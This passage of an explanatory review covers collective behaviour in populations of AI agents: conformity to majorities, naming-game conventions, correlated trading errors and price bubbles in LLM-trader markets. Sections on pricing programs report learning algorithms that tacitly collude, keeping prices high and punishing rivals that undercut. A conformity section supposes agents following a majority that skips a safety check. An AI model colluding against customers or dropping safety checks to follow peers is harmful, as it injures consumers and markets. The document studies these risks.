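These experiments give only indirect evidence about agents "alone", because the leaning h comes from the same prompts with lists of peers and so describes an agent that sees a divided group. An agent that sees no group might answer differently. "Misaligned" means only that a population has settled against its own leaning, which is harmless when the topic is pizza.

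The origin of the first majority matters more for risk without an outside shock. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on this research, attributes the wrong states to early interactions that create a false majority. In the main demonstrations, however, the researchers created the majority themselves, either in the starting position or with stubborn agents. The results show that a population can stay in a state it would not choose, but they give much less evidence that it reaches that state on its own.

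### Unanimity and the size of the group

In the earlier study *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), agents chose between meaningless options, so h was close to zero and only β mattered. With 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, until unanimity was out of reach. The formula explains where this happens. Once all N agents agree, the odds that the next one dissents are exp(−2β) to 1. Unanimity can last only if the expected number of dissenters, roughly N × exp(−2β), is below about one, which requires

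β > (ln N)/2.

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues compared it with the β they measured at each size and estimated a critical group size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo has little direct support because they ran only one full simulation with 1,000 agents. The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*, and De Marzo told Dolan that the strongest models stay coordinated in groups of over a thousand.

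These are limits on unanimity, which is a stricter condition than a lasting majority. With β = 1.5 and no leaning, unanimity breaks down above about 20 agents, but a majority of 93% can persist in a group of any size. A group too large for unanimity can therefore still take a risk together, and if the shared action is hazardous, 93% of the agents taking it is enough to cause harm.

The later opinion study contradicts the earlier one on how β changes with group size. In a check with three newer models, three opinion pairs and groups of 20 to 500, De Marzo and colleagues found that β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, while the leaning h weakened. They suggest that a longer list of peers dilutes the agent's own preference. If so, larger groups would be more likely to hold a majority against their members' leaning. The two studies differ in their models and in whether the options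 mean anything. Either difference could explain the contradiction, and nobody has tested them separately.

### Conventions that form in pairs

Agents can also converge without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play the naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt covers only the agent's last five encounters and doesn't mention a wider population.

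Populations of 24 agents with ten possible names still converged on one name, in most cases within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 did too. Because agents are rewarded for matching, their name choices are strategic complements here, as skipping was in the shortcut game. The opinion experiments did not reward agents for matching.

Groups settled on some names far more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Given the names Q and M and an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. After two failures, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. If the names in that history were swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q 84.8% of the time, but Llama chose it only 45.1% of the time. A test of the model's first choice could not reveal this bias because it appeared only in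 how the model responded to earlier rounds.

Ashery and colleagues then let a population settle on one name and added committed agents, which always used the other. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had adopted. The 2% came from a population of 48, so it was a single agent. Similar experiments with people had found a threshold of 25%. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker name switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

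### Larger groups, more predictable outcomes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the same game to study group size. They gave populations pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent has only 1,365 possible memory states. They extracted the model's probability of choosing each word in every state and simulated populations from these probabilities, which let them study groups far too large to run on the model itself.

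They found that interaction sometimes strengthened agents' existing preferences and sometimes produced a preference in a group whose members had none. It could also reverse a preference. For example, agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" at first, but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay".

In every combination that reached agreement, the winning option became more predictable as the group grew. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had almost no initial preference. They settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000.

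Flint and colleagues explain this with their own mean-field model. Instead of a single lead m, it follows the share xₖ of agents in each memory state k. A population is at rest when

xₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j) for every k,

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. As with m = tanh(βm + h), there can be two stable solutions, each attracting the group from a range of starting points. In small groups, early luck can carry the population into either range. In large groups, luck averages out, and a population that starts with empty memories goes to the same solution every time.

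The simpler formula cannot produce the reversals because h is fixed, so a large group that starts evenly split always moves towards its members' leaning. In the naming game, an agent's leaning depends on what has happened to it, so the group's direction can change. An operator who measured only h at the start could wrongly predict the group's eventual choice.

The studies seem to disagree about size partly because they measure different things.

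| Experiment | What each agent sees | Effect of a larger group |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, meaningless options | Everyone's current choice | The majority's pull weakens, and unanimity fails above a critical size |
| De Marzo and colleagues, opinion pairs | Everyone's current choice | The majority's pull holds steady or grows slightly, and the leaning weakens |
| Flint and colleagues, word pairs | Its own last five encounters | The same word wins more and more reliably |

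In the naming game, an agent's prompt is the same length whether the population has ten members or 10,000, so population size affects how much chance matters but not how an individual agent responds. In the other two experiments, the list of peers grows with the group, so individual behaviour can change as well. For a fleet of AI agents, the design of the information feed is therefore as relevant as the number of agents. A hundred agents that all read a full activity log may behave differently from a hundred that remember only their last few partners.

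Larger groups don't always agree, either. Large populations of Llama models never settled on one word from the pair "old" and "young", or from the pair "less" and "more".

### Influence between different models

All of these populations ran on copies of one model. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested how seven different open-weight models influence each other. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether it was sarcastic, and whether a commonsense claim was true. Each model first answered alone. If two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation, then decided again. An influence score of 0 means the peer had no effect, and 1 means the largest possible shift towards the peer's answer.

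Most scores were above 0.5, and they depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Average susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for average persuasiveness. This suggests that β in the formula depends mainly on the agent that is deciding. The comparison is loose, because the score measures the response to one dissenting peer with an argument, while β measures the response to a majority.

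A model's consistency when alone was a poor predictor of its resistance to conformity. Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten repetitions for about 98% of the sarcasm examples, yet its susceptibility on that task was 0.89. The most resistant model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had a susceptibility of 0.28 but was also the least consistent, with mixed answers to 58% of the examples. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant either. When large and small models from the same family disagreed, the small ones could be just as persuasive.

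gpt-oss-20b was 17% to 79% less susceptible, depending on the task, when it faced other models than when it faced a copy of itself, while Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more susceptible. In about 7% to 15% of exchanges on average, models moved away from a peer's answer and became more certain of their own.

The mean-field model extends easily to a group whose agents differ in β. If the agents have no leaning, a majority can sustain itself only when their average β is above 1. If half the agents in a fleet have a β of 1.5 and half have 0.4, the average is 0.95, so no majority would last. But this assumes that an agent's β doesn't depend on its peers, and Laustsen and colleagues' results suggest that it does.

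### Pairs that choose how much risk to take

The experiments described so far involved opinions, names and labels. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents converge in how much risk they take. Their agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, looked for food at one of nine locations. More distant locations offered larger rewards but also a higher chance that a predator would catch the agents and impose a fixed loss. Prompts gave 800 agents cautious, neutral or bold personas. Each agent made 120 choices alone and then 60 with a partner. Partners chose at the same time, went to the midpoint between their choices and shared the result equally.

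The partners converged. The table compares their choices with the average of the two personas' choices in the second half of the solo trials.

| Pair | Average location alone | Average location in pairs | Caught when alone | Caught in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and bold | 7.2 | 6.9 | 58% | 56% |
| Bold and neutral | 5.8 | 5.8 | 42% | 44% |
| Bold and cautious | 5.1 | 5.7 | 36% | 42% |
| Neutral and cautious | 3.8 | 4.1 | 21% | 26% |

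The average rose in the pairs with a cautious member because the cautious agents moved further towards their partners than their partners moved towards them. Among 764 people who did the same task, the bolder partners moved further. Agents without personas went from an average of 4.3 alone to 4.0 in pairs, so pairing doesn't make this model bolder in general.

The midpoint rule makes the convergence more striking. An agent that wants to end up at location 4 and expects its partner to choose 7 should choose 1, so partners acting on this narrow self-interest would have chosen locations farther apart.

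However, conformity isn't the only possible reason for the convergence. When alone, cautious agents had earned an average of 7.7 per trial, while members of bold-and-cautious pairs earned 15.9. A cautious agent could have learned from these rewards that it had been too cautious, and Okada and colleagues found that agents were more likely to compromise when compromising was rewarded.

The agents' adjustments also cast doubt on a strong feedback loop. People moved further when they were far from their partner, and they responded to the partner's latest move. The agents' response to distance was only about a fifth as strong, and Okada and colleagues detected no response to the latest move. In their best-fitting model of the agents' choices, 42% of agents gave their partner's outcome no positive weight. A population can tip only if its members react to one another's changes, and these agents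 reacted only weakly. Other models may behave differently, and personas may have made these agents more rigid.

### From opinions and names to risks

The formula gives a rough estimate of how large β must be for a majority to sustain a risky action. If agents facing an evenly split group take the action 5% of the time, β must be above about 3.2; if they take it 1% of the time, β must be above about 4.2. When choosing between meaningless options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a β above 3.5 in groups of 1,000 agents. If it responded to peers just as strongly when deciding whether to skip a safety check, a majority that skipped the check could persist even though each agent strongly preferred to run it.

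That condition is doubtful, because an agent choosing between two meaningless options can only be guided by the majority. De Marzo told Dolan that the set-up had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. This seems right when agents are rewarded for agreeing, as in the naming game. When an action harms the agent that takes it, the harm should strengthen the agent's bias against the action and make a majority in favour of it harder to sustain, as happened with fossil fuels. That protection may be absent if the action harms somebody else instead.

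Good private evidence may not protect agents from conformity either. Hansen and Lee's trading models kept to their own signals, whose value they could calculate, but models did conform in another preprint by De Marzo's group, which tested them on simple visual questions such as which of two lines matched a third. According to Dolan, they answered perfectly when alone but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen the wrong line, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges".

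The studies also seem to disagree about whether stronger models conform more. In both of De Marzo and colleagues' studies, more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found that they copied popular songs less. This may be because capable models are better at using whatever information they have. When the options are meaningless, they have only their peers' choices to go on, but with songs they also have the lyrics. Reasoning may matter too, since the nine-model study turned it off or minimized it wherever a model offered it, and the reasoning models in the song experiment were less susceptible. Risky decisions usually come with some evidence besides what peers choose, so the song experiment is probably the better guide to how capable agents would respond, even though nothing was at stake in it.

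## Correlation from shared design, without any communication

The agents in the opinion and naming experiments could see what others had chosen. Agents that exchange no messages and never observe one another can still act alike, for two reasons. One is similarity, which is a common cause, since copies of a model that receive the same facts tend to reach the same answer. The other is coupling through the environment, a form of interaction in which each agent's actions change the results that the others learn from.

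### What a larger fleet does not average out

Suppose N agents each estimate the value of the same asset and trade on the estimate. Each agent's trade differs from the right one by an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

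variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second doesn't depend on N. The table shows the typical size (standard deviation) of the average error when each agent's error has a typical size of $1,000.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $316 | $436 | $742 |
| 100 | $100 | $330 | $711 |
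| 10,000 | $10 | $316 | $707 |

If the correlation ρ between any two agents' errors is 0.1, the errors of ten thousand agents average out no better than those of ten independent agents. At ρ = 0.5, they average out no better than those of two. In general, a very large fleet is equivalent to 1/ρ independent agents in this respect. The agents' total error is what moves a market. If each agent's error is typically $1,000, the total for ten thousand agents is typically $100,000 if they are independent and about $7.1 million if ρ is 0.5.

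The formula holds regardless of what caused the correlation. Finding out how much of ρ comes from shared design requires measuring ρ among agents that cannot affect one another.

### How alike models trade when kept apart

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario and used a regression to subtract the part of its trades that the gap explained. They then calculated how strongly the remainders correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

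The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which pooling more models could never remove 0.010. This implies a ρ of about 0.48, so any number of such models would be worth at most about two independent ones. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Capability and a shared provider together accounted for 48% to 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the capability test, but sharing a provider had no significant effect.

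These remainders can include sensible behaviour as well as mistakes. For example, if two models both trade less when volatility is high, that counts towards ρ. Averaging five answers removes randomness that would make live agents differ, so the estimate is probably too high for single decisions. Weaker models may give noisier answers, which would lower their measured correlation even if their underlying tendencies were the same. The 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance levels imply.

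Ross and colleagues also ran the market simulations mentioned earlier, in which adding language models brought the price closer to the asset's true value. Acting alike helped in this case because the models' shared reasoning was right. The other traders bought and sold at random, and over 100 rounds the researchers moved the true value from 100 to 120 and later to 90. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded most aggressively on a mispricing had the smallest errors.

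In another version, every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower value. With only language models trading, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Every order pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's did when the comments were false.

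An agent that believed the comments would value an asset worth 120 at about 92 to 96, so one agent could have made the same mistake alone. Because the agents shared the information, none was left to correct the mistake. The researchers imposed both the false comments and the changes in value, so the experiment shows how similar agents pass on an outside error, not how they create a danger by themselves.

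Some of the correlation in the simulated market arose because all the agents started with the same cash and holdings, so they ran into their limits at about the same time, whichever model they used. A company that gives every agent in a fleet the same budget could synchronise them without noticing.

Measuring similarity in calm conditions may also miss some of the similarity between agents. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, distinguish how a trading program encodes the market from what it forecasts. Two programs that both track price trends and trading volume but weigh them differently will often disagree. But if the first sign of trouble is that lenders are withdrawing credit, neither will detect it, and both will be unprepared. Qiu and Han show mathematically that, for a given difference in the weights, similar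 encodings limit how far two forecasts can differ. Their claim that this makes markets less stable is still a hypothesis.

### Have real portfolios become more alike?

Large investment managers in the United States report their shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, used these reports to compare the portfolios of managers with at least $500 million. Their main measure, cosine similarity, is 0 for two portfolios with nothing in common and 1 for two with identical proportions. It averaged 0.089 across pairs between 2013 and 2016, and 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 37.7% to 51.9%.

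The reports don't show who used AI. Meng and Chen chose late 2016 as the dividing line because deep learning was then spreading in asset management, and they counted how often company filings mentioned AI. The yearly count correlated with portfolio similarity at 0.55, but two series that both rise over a decade usually correlate.

Portfolios can also become more alike without anyone trading. Suppose two funds each hold $20 of one shared stock and $80 of a stock that the other doesn't own. Their cosine similarity is 0.06, and it rises to 0.20 if the shared stock doubles in price. The largest technology companies, which many funds held, gained a lot of value in these years, and index funds also grew. Meng and Chen list checks for both among their robustness tests.

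To get closer to establishing a cause, Meng and Chen predicted each manager's use of AI from how much of its portfolio was in the 50 most widely held stocks before 2016 and how similar other managers' portfolios later became. But a manager that liked popular stocks in 2015 might have gone on resembling everyone else without using any AI, and they call the evidence suggestive.

Similarity peaked at 0.131 in mid-2020, when all managers faced the same outside shock, the pandemic. Quarterly data cannot show whether managers reacted to one another within hours or days, and the comparison ends in 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. The paper's figures for the correlation between assets in market crises, which rise from 0.72 in 2010 to 0.88 in 2024, come from its own model rather than from observations.

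### Learning in step

Coupling requires that one agent's results depend on what another does. Suppose two online sellers run identical pricing programs. In each round, each program charges a high or a low price and earns the profit in this table.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 36 | 18 |
| Charge low | 38 | 20 |

Each seller earns 2 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge it, even though both would earn more if both charged the high price. A high price harms customers and lets the rival undercut the seller.

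If both programs experiment by tossing separate coins, the high price earns 27 on average and the low price 29, so each program learns to charge the low price. If they happen to try the same price at the same time, the high price earns 36 and the low price 20, so each learns to charge the high price. In this second case, each program records its earnings accurately but wrongly estimates that switching to the low price would earn 20, when switching alone would earn 38.

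Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found that their programs' experiments became synchronised in this way. The programs followed the "upper confidence bound" rule, which picks the option with the highest estimated payoff plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried. The rule is not random, so identical programs with identical records always make the same next choice. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), which summarises the result, the experiments synchronise when the random noise in profits is small enough. More noise would presumably give the programs different records and stop them synchronising.

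Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed that the experiments don't have to coincide. Their programs experiment at random and independently. Each program keeps an estimate of what every price earns, and after each round it updates only the estimate for the price it just charged. Its estimate for a rarely charged price can therefore stay out of date for a long time.

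For example, suppose each program updates as the Q-learners in the fund experiment did, setting its new estimate to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest profit. Both have mostly been charging the high price. Program A has occasionally tried the low price while B charged the high one, and has earned 38 each time, so A's estimate for the low price has just overtaken its estimate for the high price. The table shows the next six rounds, in which, by chance, neither program experiments.

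| Round | A charges | A's estimates (high, low) afterwards | B charges | B's estimates (high, low) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 35.0, 35.1 | | 35.0, 30.0 |
| 1 | low | 35.0, 35.4 | high | 33.3, 30.0 |
| 4 | low | 35.0, 36.1 | high | 29.2, 30.0 |
| 5 | low | 35.0, 34.5 | low | 29.2, 29.0 |
| 6 | high | 35.1, 34.5 | high | 29.8, 29.0 |

A's low price makes B's high price unprofitable, and after four rounds B switches to the low price too. Both then earn only 20, so their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither is charging it. After one round of competition, both programs return to the high price together.

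Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It produces cycles in which the programs charge the high price most of the time. Neither program has cooperation as a goal or keeps a record of what its rival did. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes this result and that of Hansen, Misra and Pai as by-products of the algorithms' symmetry.

The effect depends on uneven updating. If each program also calculated what the other price would have earned, and updated both estimates at the same speed, its calculations would show in every round that the low price earns 2 more. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that programs that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid these cycles. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that simulations by Asker and colleagues point to the same cause.

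Researchers disagree about whether simpler pricing programs can end up charging more than the competitive price when they experiment independently. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand and then set the price that looks best. Suppose a seller loses two customers for each dollar it adds to its price and gains one for each dollar its rival adds. If the rival's price tends to rise by 50 cents whenever the seller's rises by a dollar, a program that ignores the rival will estimate that each dollar loses it only 1.5 customers, and it will charge too much. The paper finds that prices can start moving together in this way even if the sellers experiment independently. In two other studies that it cites, prices stayed competitive unless the sellers' experiments were correlated or they imitated each other's prices.

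### Collusion with and without threats

Programs that remember past prices can also keep prices high by punishing a rival that cuts its price. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that Q-learning programs learned to do this without communicating, which makes it tacit collusion.

With the profits above, a program that undercuts its rival earns an extra 2 in the current round. If both programs then charge the low price for one round before returning to the high price, the program that undercut earns 16 less in that round than it would have at the high price. It does better not to undercut as long as it values profit in the next round more than an eighth as much as profit in this one. High prices can then be an equilibrium of the repeated game, although they aren't one in a single round.

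To find out whether programs have learned such threats, researchers force one to cut its price and watch how the other responds. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes such tests, in which deep-learning programs retaliated too. It seems important to stop the programs from learning during the test, because a program that is still learning may follow a price cut without retaliating. In the six rounds above, B followed A's price cut only because its own estimate had fallen.

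Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended this work to financial markets, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts. In their simulations, several speculators had private information about an asset and used reinforcement learning to learn how to trade it. Competing speculators would normally trade heavily on what they know, which moves the price towards the asset's value and reduces their profits. The simulated speculators learned to react too little to their information and earned more than competition would allow. Prices became less informative, and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

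The programs learned in two ways to take smaller positions than they would under competition. Some learned to use threats, which worked only when prices weren't too efficient and the speculators' information advantage wasn't too large. Others shared a bias in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", and its effect persisted even in efficient markets. This bias may resemble the hot stove effect, in which a program learns from a run of bad luck to avoid an action that is usually good. If all the programs learn the same excessive caution, they all hold back at once. Because the speculators' positions are smaller, the danger falls mainly on people who rely on the price or need to trade.

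### Failing to spread out

When an action's reward falls as more agents take it, self-interested agents should spread out across different actions. Identical agents may fail to do this because nothing determines which agent should take which action.

Suppose two delivery robots each choose between chargers A and B, and a robot can charge only if it is alone. If the first chooses A with probability x and the second with probability y, the first succeeds with probability x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y. Increasing x changes this probability at a rate of 1 − 2y. Let each robot adjust its own probability of choosing A in every round by 0.05 times the corresponding rate. If both start with the same probability, it moves towards 50%, and they end up choosing the same charger half the time. If they start with a difference of just 0.01, the difference grows by 10% per round, and after 49 rounds one robot always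 chooses A and the other always chooses B.

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Symmetry Trap*. Learners with the same design and starting point converge on the equilibrium where they all randomise identically, although that equilibrium is unstable as soon as they differ. The paper reports supporting experiments with simple learners, competing firms and language models playing Hawk-Dove, a game in which two agents contest a prize and both suffer if neither backs down.

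The trap requires the agents to receive exactly the same updates. Programs that learn from their own random choices have different records after the first few rounds, which can be enough to separate them. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) treats this as an obstacle to reaching the symmetric equilibrium, because independent updates need not keep the learners alike. Karuturi and colleagues also claim that differences below a certain threshold are too small for the agents to escape the trap. This is hard to reconcile with the instability, at least in the charger example, where any difference grows. A limit on training time might explain the threshold.

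People usually manage to spread out. In experiments where participants decide whether to enter a market with limited room, total entry settles near capacity even though individual choices remain hard to predict, according to *The Coordination Gap* (2026). *The minority game* (2007), a review of similar games, also finds that people are remarkably good at learning to do so.

Copies of a language model have more difficulty making different choices. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies eight coloured balls to collect in ten steps. Both picked a ball at the same time without communicating, and if they picked the same one, neither got it. With the randomness of their output set to zero, the pair never completed the task. They chose the same obvious ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower"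 didn't help, because the labels don't determine who should take which ball.

Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped, although the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. More randomness helped as well, but Yuan and colleagues show that it has a limit. If N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

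(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If two agents independently choose among eight equally attractive balls, they pick different ones 87.5% of the time. With five agents, all five pick different balls only about 21% of the time. If one ball attracts each of two agents 90% of the time, they pick different balls in only about 19% of attempts.

The copies of DeepSeek in the fund experiment did split, even with minimal randomness. This is probably because redeeming and staying were closely balanced there, so tiny numerical differences could tip the decision, whereas one ball was the most obvious choice.

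### Seven small models and a limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reaches a conclusion that seems to favour identical agents. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for C of them. They see past demand but not C. If at most C agents try to use the resource, they win, and otherwise those that held back win.

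When the resource was scarce, identical agents that didn't learn caused the fewest overloads and identical agents that learned caused the most. From C = 4 upwards, fleets that combined different models with learning did best. Johnson concludes that diversity and learning are harmful under scarcity and helpful under abundance. However, he calculated the results for both identical fleets, and only the diverse fleets ran on actual language models, all very small (124 to 410 million parameters).

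The identical agents that don't learn are also coin-tossers, not really models. Each uses the resource with probability C/7, so average demand always equals the capacity, C. In the diverse fleets, Johnson gave the agents evenly spaced tendencies to follow or oppose their model's forecast, and average demand stayed around three or four whatever the capacity was. The table shows how often seven independent coin-tossers would overload the resource under each kind of average demand.

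| Room for | Each tries with probability C/7 | Each tries with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

The coins reproduce the crossover between three and four places. They also come close to the result for the most elaborate fleet, which overloaded a single place 91.5% of the time. The main finding may therefore reflect more how many agents tried on average than how intelligent or diverse they were.

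Grouping provides a cleaner comparison in the same experiment. When Johnson let the diverse learners form groups of agents with similar tendencies, they typically split into two opposing groups of three and a single agent. When there was room for two agents, this grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points. He attributes the reduction to the opposing groups preventing all seven agents from moving together.

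The frequency of overloads also doesn't fully measure the danger, because their size matters too. Consider a resource with room for two agents, which seven agents each try to use with probability 2/7. If they choose independently, they overload it in 32% of rounds, by 1.4 agents on average. If all seven always make the same choice, they overload it slightly less often, in 29% of rounds, but by five agents each time. The resource is unused in the remaining rounds.

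## Price feedback in markets of AI traders

AI traders affect each other through the price, even if they never exchange messages or see each other's orders. When one agent buys, the price rises a little. Other agents that take the rise as a sign of further gains then buy too, which raises the price again.

### A rule for feedback

Suppose some agents in a market are trend-followers, which buy after a rise and sell after a fall. If the price has just changed by r percent, the next change is

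next change = k × r + small noise,

where

k = share of trend-followers × their sensitivity × price impact.

Sensitivity is the number of units a trend-follower buys for each 1% rise in price. Price impact is the percentage by which the price would rise if every agent bought one unit.

With a sensitivity of 2 and an impact of 1, a 40% share of trend-followers gives k = 0.8. A chance price rise of 1% then leads to further rises of 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, which shrink toward zero and bring the total to 5%, including the first rise. With a 60% share, k is 1.2 and each rise is larger than the one before, so the total reaches about 32% after ten more rounds. The tipping point is a 50% share, where k is 1. The first rise can come from the agents' own random choices, so growth can start without an outside shock.

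An operator could raise k unintentionally. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), for example, some learning agents earn rewards for trading in the direction of recent price moves. Rewarding agents for beating their peers might also raise k, if they learn to treat a rising asset as one their peers already hold.

### What stops the growth

Real prices don't grow like this for long. Trend-followers run out of money and lenders restrict what they can borrow, so their orders cannot keep growing in proportion to the price. Exchanges can also halt trading. The other main limit is selling by traders who think the price is above what the asset is worth.

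Simulated markets usually include both trend-based and value-based trading. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard rule in which each trader's forecast is a weighted average of a return to the true value, a continuation of the recent trend, and noise. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Franke and Westerhoff in which a larger share of trend-based traders amplified booms and busts, while a larger share of value-based traders steadied prices.

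Adding value traders may not be enough to steady the market, however. Suppose they push the price back by a tenth of its gap from the true value in every round, while k stays at 1.2. A chance rise of 1% carries the price to 5.5% above its true value five rounds later and to almost 15% below it eleven rounds after that, and the next swing is larger still. In this linear model, the price shows growing swings or runaway growth whenever k is above 1, however strongly value traders pull it towards the true value. Value traders can steady the market by replacing trend-followers, which lowers k, or by trading disproportionately more when the gap is wide.

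Language models may not switch from following price trends to valuing assets when they should. Li and colleagues had 32 agents trade five American stocks and reconsider every ten trading days whether to rely on price trends or on company accounts. They prompted half the agents to care about mispricing. These agents were not significantly better than the rest at switching to company accounts when prices strayed from estimated value, in any of the four models tested. Agents prompted to dislike losses tended to keep their trading style after losing money, which could keep trend-followers in the market after a fall. The agents traded at the actual prices of 2024, which their orders could not move, so this experiment contains no price feedback.

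### Bubbles around a constant value

News might justify any rise in a real share price, but experimenters can rule this out by fixing the asset's true value. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 language models, repeating an experiment with human participants that Hommes and colleagues published in 2008.

Six agents forecast the price of one asset for 50 rounds. It pays an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate is 5%, so its true value is 3/0.05 = 60 throughout. The agents know both numbers, but not the formula that sets the price:

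price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05.

The price is 60 if every agent forecasts 60, and about 98 if every agent forecasts 100. Each agent earns more the closer its forecast is to the actual price, and earns nothing if it is off by more than 7. Forecasts are therefore strategic complements, meaning that when the others forecast a high price, an agent has to forecast one too to be right.

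The feedback rule fits this market closely. An agent forecasting the next price has prices only up to the previous round, so it must forecast two rounds ahead. If it extends the latest change, it adds that change twice, which makes its sensitivity 2. The price impact is 1/1.05, so k is 1.9 when all six agents do this.

According to the instructions, the first prices will probably lie between 0 and 100. If all six agents start by forecasting 50 and then extend each change in this way, the price rises slowly at first, passes 60 in round 5, reaches 128 in round 8 and 528 in round 11, and peaks at 955 in round 13. It stops rising because the experimenters capped forecasts at 1,000, a limit an agent discovers only when it tries to exceed it. The price then falls because there is no upward trend left to extend.

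Several models produced similar bubbles. The table gives averages for some of them, with peak prices calculated from the published deviations. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

| Traders | Markets run | Markets with a bubble | Peak price | Rounds from start of bubble to peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think (7B) | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
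| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

People also formed bubbles, but theirs took about twice as long to build as most of the models' bubbles. Ten of the 15 models formed no bubbles. Seven of these still made biased forecasts, and only three (GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models) kept the price at or very near 60.

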